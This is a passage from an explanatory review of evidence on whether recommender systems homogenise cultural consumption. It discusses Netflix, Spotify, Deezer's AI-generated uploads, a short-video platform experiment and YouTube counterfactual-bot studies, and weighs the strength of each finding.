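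The statistic itself may be another cause, because it covers a user's whole history, which keeps growing. For example, a listener who each month plays one favourite artist eight times and two new artists once each has a Gini of 0.47 after the first month. After 24 months they have played the favourite 192 times and 48 other artists once each, and their Gini is 0.78. Their habits haven't changed, and they have now heard 49 artists instead of three, yet by this measure their listening has become much less diverse. The appendix also plots how much of the catalogue each user has tried, which would help to show whether this is happening, but the paper doesn't discuss that result.

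To measure the effect of recommendations, a researcher has to compare, at the same date, users who follow them with otherwise identical users who don't. Suppose the average Gini goes from 0.5 to 0.7 without recommendations and from 0.4 to 0.6 with them. Both groups have narrowed, but at each date the recommender's users have more variety than they would have had without it. The end-state comparison that Barlacchi and colleagues distrust is this same test, with zero adoption as the control group. They report that the curves for different adoption rates start at different levels and then rise in much the same way, so where the recommender increased individual variety, most of that increase seems to have lasted.

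It is less certain how much users benefit from the increase. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, the top artists gained plays but almost no new listeners. The individual Gini fell because people divided their time more evenly among artists they already played, which Barlacchi and colleagues decline to call exploration.

Their collective results are easier to attribute to the recommender. On Amazon, concentration at first rose faster at higher adoption rates, and users who followed more recommendations became more alike. These increases slowed over the months, so the simulated market seemed to be approaching a limit. On Last.fm, similarity fell very slightly over time, and its average across all eight recommenders was lower at higher adoption rates.

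### Tastes that cannot change

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' tastes stay the same throughout, so any homogenisation is a change in consumption alone. The simulation supports the first link in the argument for entrenchment, but it also means that convergence in what a platform's users play is not, by itself, evidence for the second link.

The simulated users in Barlacchi and colleagues' study can change more. Once a user has bought a recommended item several times, it can become one of their past favourites and reappear among the candidates for their independent choices, much as a habit would. But the researchers assumed this rule, so the simulation can't provide evidence for it. The users also have very little taste to change, because nothing in the formula represents a lasting liking for a particular artist. Apart from the popularity term, it contains a bonus for rare items,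 random noise and the user's average number of interactions, which is the same for every item and so doesn't affect which one they pick. The simulation also lacks a true utility like the one in the earlier simulation, so it can't show whether the extra similarity on Amazon was more than people's tastes would justify.

Other models assume that preferences drift, so they can show what would follow if exposure changed taste but can't test whether it does. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, for example, models users who gradually drift towards the content the system recommends while the system adapts to their new preferences, and works out when the two processes reinforce each other.

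Chaney and colleagues' simulated users consume one item every round, and Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated users buy or play as much as the real people did, however poor the recommendations are. Because these users can't leave, a recommender that served them badly would lose no business, so the simulations can't test whether changed tastes or habits help keep a system in place.

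## Netflix: what happened when the recommender improved

Real subscribers, unlike the simulated ones, can ignore bad recommendations by searching for something else or watching nothing. Aridor and colleagues' holdback experiment shows how roughly 8.5 million Netflix subscribers responded when the recommendations improved. From February to April 2025, Netflix kept the control group's recommender unchanged while the other subscribers got each improvement as it was released.

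The improvements were routine. Engineers redesigned the models that rank titles, changed how much plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings count in training, built specialised rankers for parts of the interface and updated the models' input data. Netflix had tested separately that each change helped, so a rise in viewing was to be expected. But no change was designed to favour titles of any particular popularity, so viewing in the experiment could have become either more or less concentrated.

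### Away from the biggest hits

The researchers sorted titles by their number of plays into "superstars" (the top 5%), a "middle tail" (the next 45%) and a "long tail" (the bottom half). In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, roughly the size of Netflix's American one, these groups would contain 350, 3,150 and 3,500 titles. The improved recommender showed people fewer superstars and more of the middle tail, and their plays shifted the same way, while the long tail hardly changed.

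| Measure | Change compared with the frozen recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of session-opening plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

The concentration of plays fell only about a fifth as much as the concentration of recommendations. This supports the first step in the argument for entrenchment, that recommendations affect what people watch, but it also shows that the effect can be weak when people can search for a hit or continue a series they have already started.

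The HHI is also the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. With millions of subscribers, those two plays almost always come from different people, so a lower HHI means that different people play the same title less often. The better recommender slightly reduced homogenisation by this measure. The average subscriber also played more titles, so individual and collective variety rose together, contrary to the diversity paradox. But the HHI counts only titles, so it would also fall if people spread out over more titles in the same style.

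### Why a system short of data falls back on hits

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model of three titles: a superstar (S), a moderately popular title (M) and a niche title (L). The recommender suggests one title to each viewer and tries to pick that viewer's favourite. If the favourite is M, it succeeds with probability $q_M$ and otherwise recommends S. The same goes for L, with probability $q_L$. If $p_M$ and $p_L$ are the shares of viewers whose favourites are M and L, the three titles' shares of recommendations are

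$$f_M = p_M q_M, \qquad f_L = p_L q_L, \qquad f_S = 1 - f_M - f_L.$$

Suppose that out of 100 viewers, 50 like S best, 40 like M best and 10 like L best. A recommender that identifies half of M's fans and a tenth of L's, and recommends S to everyone else, will recommend S to 79 people, M to 20 and L to 1. If those success rates rise to three quarters and a fifth, the numbers become 68, 30 and 2. The success rate for L has doubled, but L has so few fans that only one more person is recommended it. The HHI of recommendations falls from 0.66 to 0.55.

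The paper's appendix explains why the system would fall back on S in the first place. The recommender knows each title's general appeal, $\mu_j$, and has a noisy estimate, $\eta_{ij}$, of how much more or less than average viewer $i$ would like it. It ranks titles by

$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j \eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of data about the title, $\delta$ is the quality of the technology and $\sigma^2$ is how much individual tastes vary. The weight $w_j$ is close to 0 when data are scarce or the technology is poor, which leaves little except general appeal to rank by.

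For example, suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1 and a viewer likes the hit as much as the average person does. M has one point less general appeal than the hit, but the recommender estimates that this viewer likes M three points more than most people do. If $\lambda_M$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.25, the weight is 0.2, so the estimate adds only 0.6 points and the viewer gets the hit. If better technology raises $\delta$ to 1, the weight becomes 0.5, so the estimate adds 1.5 points and the viewer gets M. Even with the better technology, a niche title with three points less general appeal than the hit and a quarter of M's data would still lose to the hit if the estimate for this viewer were five points above average, because that estimate would add only one point.

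This kind of popularity bias is statistically sound, because the popular title is the best guess when the evidence about a viewer is weak. The bias shrinks as the evidence gets stronger.

In the model, middle-tail titles gain most from improvements only when the recommender is moderately good. When it is poor, improvements mainly help match people with superstars, and when it is extremely good, they mainly help niche titles. Aridor and colleagues believe Netflix is in between, and the experiment supports this. But assuming that middle-tail titles gain most is nearly the same as predicting that recommendations will shift towards them, so the result is better evidence of where Netflix stands than of whether the theory is right. A new service with little data could be at a different stage.

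This may help reconcile Netflix's results with the simulations in which recommenders concentrated consumption. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor suggests that the recommenders of ten years ago may have made audiences cluster around fewer titles, and that today's do much better. Barlacchi and colleagues also trained the recommenders in their simulations on far less data than Netflix has. But scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because their Last.fm data were sparser than their Amazon data, and the effects were much smaller on Last.fm.

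The model has no feedback loop because it fixes the amount of data about each title. On a real service, recommending M leads to more plays of M and so more data about it. A good recommender might therefore spread viewing further with each retraining, while a poor one that showed only hits would never gather data on anything else, as with song B in the two-song example. The experiment wasn't designed to detect either process. Netflix has over 300 million subscribers and fewer than 3% of them took part, so most of the data about any title came from people outside the test.

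### Whether viewers were better off

People watched more, but in the model that doesn't mean they benefited. Suppose that watching nothing is worth 0 to a viewer, M is worth −1, S is worth −3 and the bonus $b$ for being recommended is 2. Recommending S raises its total only to −1, so the viewer watches nothing, but recommending M raises its total to +1, so the viewer watches it. Every additional viewer in the model likewise has a true utility below zero for the title they watch.

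Whether that viewer gains depends on what the bonus is. If it reflects the effort saved by not searching, the viewer is better off, because the title was worth watching but not worth searching for. If it comes from the title's prominent place on the screen, the viewer would have been better off skipping the title, but the viewing figures would be the same in both cases.

Aridor and colleagues therefore also looked at how people responded to what they played. Subscribers with the improved recommender finished 1.3% more titles in total, whether finishing meant watching for 15, 30 or 45 minutes (or to the end of anything shorter). They also gave 0.57% more thumbs up. But the share of played titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they gave a thumbs up. The shares for 15 and 45 minutes hardly moved, and the share given a thumbs down didn't change significantly.

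Those results can be consistent with better recommendations. Someone who finishes six titles out of ten, then starts an eleventh with an even chance of finishing it, can expect to finish more titles but a smaller share of them. Subscribers did tend to prefer the titles they tried earlier to those they tried later. The researchers tried to exclude the extra plays by calculating the best and worst cases for what they might have been, but the range was too wide to show whether the remaining titles suited people better or worse. The experiment therefore shows that people found more titles they liked, but not whether the titles they switched to suited them better than the ones they gave up, as the model assumes.

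The rise in reliance can't settle the third link, because better lists alone would produce it. Aridor and colleagues counted only the first play of each session, so a run of episodes couldn't inflate the figure, and they counted plays from recommendations separately from plays that came from searches, saved titles or unfinished titles. Their model holds the bonus $b$ constant for all 60 days, so the whole increase in the model comes from better lists. But they note that its predictions would also hold if $b$ had grown, as it would if people had begun to give recommendations more weight. The increase also doesn't show whether people lose their own judgement as they rely more on recommendations.

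The effects on viewing held steady or grew from week to week, so they weren't just a response to novelty. But two months is a short time for tastes to change, and the experiment measured taste only by what people did on Netflix.

### Going back ten years

The 0.21% rise in days with a play is about a twentieth of what Aridor and colleagues estimate Netflix gained over the previous decade. Their estimate, in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, comes from a model fitted to 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans. They used the model to simulate a return to Netflix's older methods, rather than testing one on real subscribers.

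In the model, each subscriber chooses one title a day or watches nothing. A title's appeal is the match between its characteristics and the subscriber's taste, plus a bonus that depends on where it appears on the homepage. The model estimates titles' characteristics from who watches them, without a list of genres or actors, and estimates each subscriber's taste from what they have already watched.

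Replacing Netflix's current recommender with the older matrix factorisation method would cut engagement, the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day, by 4%. A plain popularity ranking would cut it by 12% and random recommendations by 16%. Matrix factorisation and the popularity ranking would also each raise the concentration of viewing, measured by the HHI, by more than a third. Random recommendations would lower it by only 2.5%, so the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would, while making subscribers considerably more likely to watch something.

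Random suggestions would reduce engagement by only 16%, even though recommendations are claimed to drive 80% of viewing, so most people would evidently find something else to watch. The study also compares the chance that someone plays a title recommended to them with the chance that an average subscriber plays it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap exists because the recommender picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 42% because those people respond more strongly than others to seeing it recommended. The remaining 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on an average subscriber, which is still enough to roughly triple their chance of playing the title.

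The model separates taste from the effect of a recommendation by comparing subscribers who saw different lists even though the recommender had the same information about them. It treats these differences as chance. They arise partly because Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to learn.

The researchers checked this assumption with a separate randomised experiment, which ran for five weeks with about a million subscribers in each group. Each of eight groups saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of a random selection from outside it. The researchers then worked out where the lost plays went, using the diversion ratio

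$$D_k = \frac{\text{change in plays of title } k}{\text{plays lost by the titles shown less often}}.$$

If those titles lost 100 plays and title $k$ gained 20, the ratio would be 0.2. The researchers fitted the model only to the control group and used it to predict the ratios for the other groups. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual ratios and explained 73% of their variation.

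That is a demanding test for a model of this kind, and it makes the estimates much more credible than the model's fit to past viewing would. But the changes were no larger than those in Netflix's everyday tests, and replacing the entire recommender would be a far bigger step. The comparison also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation that Netflix never ran, so it may overstate the progress since then. On the other hand, the researchers think the true losses would probably be larger, because subscribers would come to trust a worse recommender less.

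The model is less useful for the second link. It infers taste from viewing history, so it counts any lasting influence of past recommendations as the subscriber's own taste. The researchers decline to make precise claims about how much subscribers benefit.

The two studies are the strongest evidence so far against the view that better prediction must concentrate consumption. They compare recommenders with one another, so they don't show how widely viewing would spread if critics or programmers chose instead. They also come from people with an interest in the answer. Everyone who wrote the holdback paper was working for Netflix. Five of the six researchers behind the structural model were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Aridor, had been a paid contractor.

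### Steering viewers to the platform's own titles

Both studies treat the recommender as a tool for finding what each viewer would most like to watch, but Netflix also produces films and series and might gain from promoting them over better matches. *Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing* (Leung, Qi and Strumpf, 2026) provides some outside evidence. It found that Netflix's own productions were significantly more likely to appear in its Top 10 than other titles that were about as popular elsewhere, as measured by Wikipedia page visits. Entering the Top 10 then increased a title's viewing, as a high place in the chart did for songs at Music Lab. The increase was smaller on devices with a long history of Netflix viewing, perhaps because personalised recommendations made the general chart less important there.

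The extra Top 10 appearances don't prove favouritism. People can often watch a licensed series on another service or on disc, but may have to go to Netflix for one of its own, so two equally famous series could have audiences of very different sizes on Netflix. The Top 10 is also the same for everyone in a country, so a bias in it wouldn't show that the personalised lists were biased too.

Netflix pays a fixed fee for the titles it licenses, so it doesn't save money when somebody watches one of its own instead. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) shows why a platform might still steer viewers. In its model, a platform owns title A and licenses title B from a supplier for each of two periods. Viewers don't know which title suits them better, but the platform does. The platform agrees the fee for B and collects subscriptions before it makes its first recommendations, so they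 can't change that period's income, but they can affect the next period's negotiations and prices.

Recommending A more often strengthens the platform's position with the supplier. Viewers who have been told that A suits them expect more from a service that offers only A, so the platform could more easily do without B and can pay less for it. Drugov and Jeon call this the outside-option effect, and it always favours the platform's own title. The other influence, the perceived-surplus effect, favours whichever title is better overall, because viewers who believe that the better title suits them will pay more for the full service. If $b$ now stands for the bias towards A and $\alpha$ for the platform's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, the effect of bias on the next period's profit is

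$$\frac{\partial \Pi_2}{\partial b} = \alpha \cdot (\text{perceived-surplus effect}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{outside-option effect}).$$

When the platform's own title, A, is better than B, both effects favour it. When B is better, they conflict, and the result depends on the platform's bargaining power, $\alpha$. Suppose honest recommendations would send 30% of viewers to A. With $\alpha = 0.65$, the platform recommends A to 39% of them. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it recommends A to only 12%, steering people away from its own production, because a platform that already keeps most of the gains from a deal has more reason to increase what viewers will pay than to improve its fallback. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would recommend A to everyone, and viewers, who understand the incentive, would ignore the advice and watch B.

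In an earlier version of their paper, Leung, Qi and Strumpf (2025) used data from tens of millions of American smart TVs and found that subscribers were significantly more likely to cancel after a licensed series left Netflix, though not after a film did. This suggests that the owner of a popular series has bargaining power, because Netflix can lose subscribers if the owner withdraws it. Netflix therefore has a reason to build up its own series.

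Drugov and Jeon suggest that the perceived-surplus effect may be another source of popularity bias. If so, better inference wouldn't remove it, because the platform in their model already knows exactly what suits each viewer and still recommends the generally better title.

The bias reduces the profits of both the platform and the supplier, because viewers expect it and pay less for a service that will sometimes mislead them. The platform would earn more if it could commit to honest recommendations, but viewers can't observe the bias, so they have no reason to believe a promise of honesty.

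## Spotify: what listeners hear and what musicians supply

Netflix's concentration figures don't measure how similar titles are to one another, but two studies of Spotify take similarity into account. Their data come from 2018 and 2019, so they describe an older version of Spotify.

### How varied is a person's listening?

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) measured the similarity between songs using 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. An algorithm learned to predict each song in a playlist from the songs around it. In the process, it gave every song an embedding, a list of 40 numbers that works like a position on a map. Songs that often appear in the same playlists end up close together.

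The researchers then measured how widely each listener's songs were spread. If someone plays song $j$ $w_j$ times, and $\vec{s}_j$ is its embedding, their average position $\vec{\mu}$ and their generalist-specialist score are

$$\vec{\mu} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \vec{s}_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad GS = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(\vec{s}_j, \vec{\mu})}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A specialist, whose songs are all alike, scores close to 1, and a generalist scores lower. Someone who divides their plays evenly between two very similar Beatles songs would score almost 1. Someone who divides them evenly between a funk song and a Gregorian chant whose embeddings are equal in length and at right angles would score 0.71. The Gini coefficient would be the same in both cases.

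The main dataset covers about 70 billion plays by over 100 million users in July 2019, though the analysis focuses on paying subscribers. Anderson and colleagues called listening "organic" when people searched for songs, used their own collections or played other users' playlists. They called it "programmed" when Spotify's playlists or radio stations chose the songs. For the vast majority of subscribers, organic listening was more varied than programmed listening.

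This is a correlation, and the researchers note that people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something else. The score also tends to be higher for people who have played fewer songs. Someone who plays $n$ songs equally often, with song vectors all at right angles to one another, scores $1/\sqrt{n}$, so two songs give 0.71 and four give 0.5. If subscribers had fewer programmed plays than organic ones, their programmed listening could look narrower even if both drew on the same range of music. Anderson and colleagues adjust for the amount of listening elsewhere, but they mention no adjustment in this comparison.

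Programmed listening also includes playlists compiled by Spotify's editors, so algorithms may not be responsible for the whole gap. *Follow the guides* (2021) separates algorithmic from editorial recommendations and finds that they may have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener. It also compares streaming with French radio. The stations generally repeated songs more than streaming users did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists.

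Anderson and colleagues also compared subscribers' listening in July 2018 and July 2019. Subscribers whose listening had become more varied did more of it from their own playlists and less from programmed sources. This is another correlation, and it could arise without any change in taste. If people's listening from their own playlists is already more varied, doing more of it will make their overall listening more varied, even if they choose the same songs from those playlists as before.

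Subscribers who listened more widely than others tended to still do so a year later, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. This suggests a lasting trait, but the correlation wouldn't reveal a narrowing that affected everyone equally.

People who listened more widely were also more likely to keep using Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, the share who left within a year was 30 percentage points above the service's average for specialists and 5 points above it for generalists. Among highly active subscribers, it was 3 points above the average for specialists and 7 points below it for generalists. The opposite pattern would be more likely if narrow tastes made people dependent on a service, as in some versions of the third link. But keen music fans may both listen widely and keep paying, so the figures don't show that variety makes people stay.

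The study's only causal evidence comes from a one-week test with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version. Spotify randomly varied how it ranked songs in decade-themed playlists. Ranking songs by closeness to the listener's average position, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26% among specialists and 10% among generalists. Spotify therefore gains the most plays in the short term by serving narrow tastes, although listeners with broad tastes are more likely to stay. The test didn't measure whether either ranking narrowed anyone's taste.

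Even if recommendations narrow listening, people may still hear more variety than they did before streaming. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg in which people who took up streaming listened to more music and a greater variety of it.

### Podcast recommendations, before and after withdrawal

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, everyone in the test saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country. Spotify didn't update either set of recommendations during the test,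 so the experiment separates the effect of personalisation from that of retraining.

| Measure | Effect of personalised recommendations |
|---|---|
| Users who played any podcast | +36.33% |
| Podcast plays per user | +28.90% |
| Individual diversity, among people who would have listened anyway | −11.29% |
| Differences between listeners | +5.96% |
| Gini of plays across the top 1,000 podcasts | from 0.692 to 0.642 |

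Each person's listening became narrower while listening across the group became more varied, the reverse of the diversity paradox. The collective result agrees with Netflix's experience that personalisation spreads consumption across more titles than a popularity ranking does. But both groups in Holtz and colleagues' experiment received recommendations, so it doesn't show what people would have played without any.

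The individual result is less secure. Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity as the entropy of a person's plays across 13 podcast categories,

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of plays in category $c$. Entropy is 0 if all the plays are in one category and 0.69 if two categories get half each. Among everyone who played a podcast, it was 11.51% lower with personalised recommendations, but that isn't a causal estimate, because personalisation also attracted people who wouldn't otherwise have listened. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group. That estimate assumes that age, gender and length of membership account for the relevant differences between them and the extra listeners.

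Listeners in the comparison group averaged about 1.6 podcast plays, so most had little chance to show varied tastes. Much of the entropy must come from how the researchers split each play among all of a podcast's categories. Someone who played one podcast scored 0.69 if it had two category tags and 0 if it had one. Personalisation may have led people to podcasts with fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the difference this explains.

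Personalisation also increased plays that started outside the home page by 10%. The researchers see this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people seek out for themselves, and potentially their preferences. But these plays would also increase if people found a podcast on the home page and later returned to it through search.

The effects shrank quickly when the test ended, and some disappeared. These later results are more informative about preferences than those during the test, because they come close to showing what happens when a recommender is switched off. They suggest that two weeks of personalised recommendations didn't leave people with a lasting new habit. But the clean comparison was short, because Spotify relaunched the personalised row for all users in late May, so after about three weeks the comparison group could start to catch up. Two weeks of podcast suggestions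 also can't show the effect of years of music recommendations, particularly if people come to like unfamiliar styles slowly.

### Music made for playlists

The argument for entrenchment has so far considered only listeners and treated the catalogue as fixed. In the two-song example, the service could have corrected its mistake at any time by playing song B. But if musicians stop recording songs like B because nobody hears them, the service will have no new ones to try. The system could then become entrenched through supply, even if listeners' tastes never changed. For this to happen, musicians would have to respond to what the recommender rewards, and their response would have to displace other work.

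The journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* and in her book *Mood Machine* (2025) that Spotify had filled many playlists for activities such as sleeping and concentrating with tracks that production companies supplied on terms favourable to Spotify. Musicians recorded simple, unobtrusive pieces for these playlists, often for a flat fee and under invented names. Spotify denied that it had encouraged its editors to add this music to playlists, and had earlier denied creating fake artists.

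If Pelly's account is right, both cost and predicted demand influenced these playlists. Spotify would save money by steering people to cheaper tracks, whereas Netflix pays fixed licence fees. The reporting is good evidence that some musicians make music to order for playlists. It doesn't show how much other ambient music or jazz would have existed without the playlists, and background music was a business long before streaming.

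Discovery Mode, which Spotify launched in 2020, lets other musicians trade income for exposure. Artists can flag a track for extra consideration by the algorithms behind Spotify's radio, autoplay and some mixes, and Spotify takes a 30% commission on the royalties from plays there, according to The Plunge Daily's *Spotify Pushes to Dismiss ‘Payola’ Lawsuit, Says Users Waived Right to Sue*. An artist needs about 43% more of those plays to earn the same as before, unless the promotion also increases listening elsewhere.

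Lawmakers worry that artists may feel they have to take part. Suppose, for illustration, that two artists each get 100 autoplay plays and earn one cent per play. If one flags a song and the plays split 150 to 50, that artist earns 105 cents after the commission and the other earns 50. The second artist can raise their income to 70 cents by joining too, but the plays then return to 100 each, so both artists earn 70 cents instead of the original 100. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much Spotify promotes flagged songs and whether that promotion leads people to listen to more music overall.

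Spotify says its internal data show that participants gain more followers and that people save their songs more often. But artists choose which songs to flag and may choose those already doing well, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit. Promoted plays also enter the listening log, and unless Spotify corrects for the promotion, its models will treat them as ordinary evidence of taste.

In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify, claiming that Discovery Mode was a modern form of payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play records. Legal Newsline's *Payola class action against Spotify heads to arbitration* quotes a Spotify spokesperson who called the allegations "nonsense" and said the feature doesn't buy plays or affect editorial playlists, and that the company discloses it. In April 2026 a judge sent the case to private arbitration because Capolongo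 had accepted Spotify's terms of use, without deciding whether her claims were true. Texas's attorney general has opened an investigation into Spotify and other companies.

### Half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

AI has made tracks extremely cheap to produce, and a producer who spends almost nothing on a track can accept lower royalties more easily than a band that has paid for a studio. The best public figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that detects fully AI-generated music with its own software. Infobae's *Deezer ya registra más de 90.000 nuevas canciones creadas por IA* (2026) reports an increase from 10,000 tracks a day in January 2025, or 10% of uploads, to 75,000 a day in April 2026, or 44%. By June the figure was nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*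 (2026).

These figures roughly suggest that AI tracks have so far added to other uploads rather than replaced them. Deezer must have received about 90,000 other tracks a day in January 2025 and about 95,000 in April 2026. However, the number of tracks can't show whether musicians are changing what they make, and the "other" category includes music made partly with AI.

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release from October, reports that fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. The fraud typically involves bots playing tracks to collect royalties. At the 85% rate, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

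Much of the new supply is therefore meant to collect royalties rather than to appeal to listeners. It can still affect musicians. Many services divide royalties in proportion to streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains, so any fake streams that a service fails to remove reduce everyone else's share. Deezer says it doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it detects. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that TIDAL has adopted a policy of denying royalties to fully AI-generated tracks, and that Apple Music and Qobuz have introduced AI labels.

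Deezer attributes the low listening figures to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. But it has no comparison group that receives AI recommendations, so the figures don't show how much recommendations affect what people hear. Listeners may have little interest in the tracks anyway. Sound quality alone probably doesn't explain the low figures, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test.

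Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. They had mostly built their collections on other services, so AI tracks can evidently reach ordinary listeners there. But one track in a collection is a very low threshold, and people who switch services may be unusual. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large.

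In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. As with song B, the lack of plays is weak evidence that nobody would like these tracks, because Deezer had stopped recommending them. In this case, though, the company did so deliberately, because the tracks were made with AI.

### An experiment on people who make videos

These cases show producers responding to playlists, promotion and payments, but none includes a comparison group. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues provide causal evidence from a large video app they call Platform V. Its users can upload short videos as well as watch them.

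For eight days in January 2021, the app stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to a tenth of its users and recommended other creators' videos instead. Another tenth kept the normal recommendations. The researchers analysed a sample of 100,000 people from the two groups who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month.

The change cut the typical popularity of the creators people saw by about 26%. People spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their new videos attracted about as many likes, comments and shares over the next two years as the comparison group's, and their follower counts were no different at the end of the test. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the change affected the quantity of videos but not their quality, though they note that the engagement comparison isn't cleanly causal because the change also influenced who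 uploaded anything.

So recommending popular creators can discourage other people from making things. People may have uploaded more because they spent less time watching, or because seeing lesser-known creators made success look more achievable. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Neither explanation requires creators to adapt their work to the recommender. The experiment changed which videos people saw but not how the app treated their own uploads, and it didn't record what the new videos were about. The app also doesn't pay people to upload, unlike the streaming services that pay musicians royalties. The results therefore support the claim that a recommender affects how much people produce, but not that it makes their work more alike. To test that, a platform could offer a random group of creators extra promotion for one kind of video and see whether they made fewer of the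 other kinds.

The experiment shows how a platform could overlook an effect on supply. A company that judged its recommender only by viewing time would see the 1.34% loss and go back to promoting popular creators. Zeng and colleagues' model of how people divide their time suggests that for several groups of users the extra uploads would be worth more to the platform than the lost viewing, though this depends on how much the platform values an additional video.

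### Has recorded music become more alike?

In *Does Digitization Lead to the Homogenization of Cultural Content?*, Bourreau, Moreau and Wikström compared the acoustic features of songs that reached the charts between 1990 and 2015, and found that hits became more varied as digital distribution spread. This counts against the idea that digital distribution as a whole has made popular music more uniform.

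The chart data are weaker evidence about recommenders. Charts record which songs succeeded, so they can't show what musicians stopped making. Digital distribution also made it much cheaper to release a song, which could increase variety even if recommenders were reducing it. And the data end in 2015, the year Spotify launched Discover Weekly, its personalised weekly playlist, so they cover very little of the period in which musicians could adapt to personalised recommendations.

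## Video feeds: experiments that separate the viewer's taste from the recommender's push

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube's recommender kept offering people more extreme versions of whatever they were watching. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and political videos led to conspiracy theories. Viewing histories can't settle whether she was right, because people who already want ultramarathon videos will also end up watching them. Researchers have since tried to separate the viewer's taste from the recommender's influence by experiment. Much of this work uses political videos, so its results don't apply directly to culture.

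### Bots that copy a viewer and then obey the recommender

For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. Thirty-two were almost entirely centrist, and 93 included many videos from far-right channels. Histories of the far-right type made up only about 1% of the full panel's histories, so the researchers deliberately included far more of them than random selection would have produced.

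For each history, four automated accounts, or bots, watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed the recommender instead. One always took the top sidebar video, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

The bot that keeps copying the person is what makes the test informative. *PersonaAct* (2026) reports that simulated users of Bilibili, a Chinese video site, saw recommendations from fewer and fewer categories as they went on watching. That is a real change in what the site showed them. But a person with the same interests might have searched for an equally narrow range of videos, so the decline alone doesn't show that the recommender narrowed anyone's viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could make that comparison.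 They gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, with 0 as neutral, and calculated

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{person}} - y_{\text{recommender}},$$

where each $y$ is the average score of the videos watched in the second half. If the person's videos averaged 0.20 and the recommender's 0.12, the gap would be 0.08, meaning that the person went further than the recommender would have taken them. A negative gap would mean that the recommender was pushing beyond the person's taste.

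The gap was positive for all three ways of following recommendations and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a regression that controlled for what each person had watched in the first half, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. These are moderate differences, since the standard deviation of the scores was 0.08. The gap didn't change as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign of a gradual move towards extremes. Results were similar for viewers of far-left channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

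This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing people past their existing tastes, but it doesn't show what they would have watched without a recommender. Each person's real history already includes recommended videos that they clicked on. Someone with extreme tastes might pick the most extreme of 30 sidebar videos, which a bot choosing at random would usually miss, and might never have found that video without the sidebar. The experiment also takes each person's taste as given. If years of recommendations had helped to form that taste, all four bots would reflect that influence.

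If recommendations are closer to the centre than what far-left and far-right users watch, following them makes those users' viewing more alike. Two people whose viewing averages −0.20 and +0.20 are 0.40 apart. If both switch to recommendations 0.05 closer to zero, the distance falls to 0.30. In politics this is described as "moderating", but a music service that moved its listeners towards the middle in the same way would be homogenising their listening.

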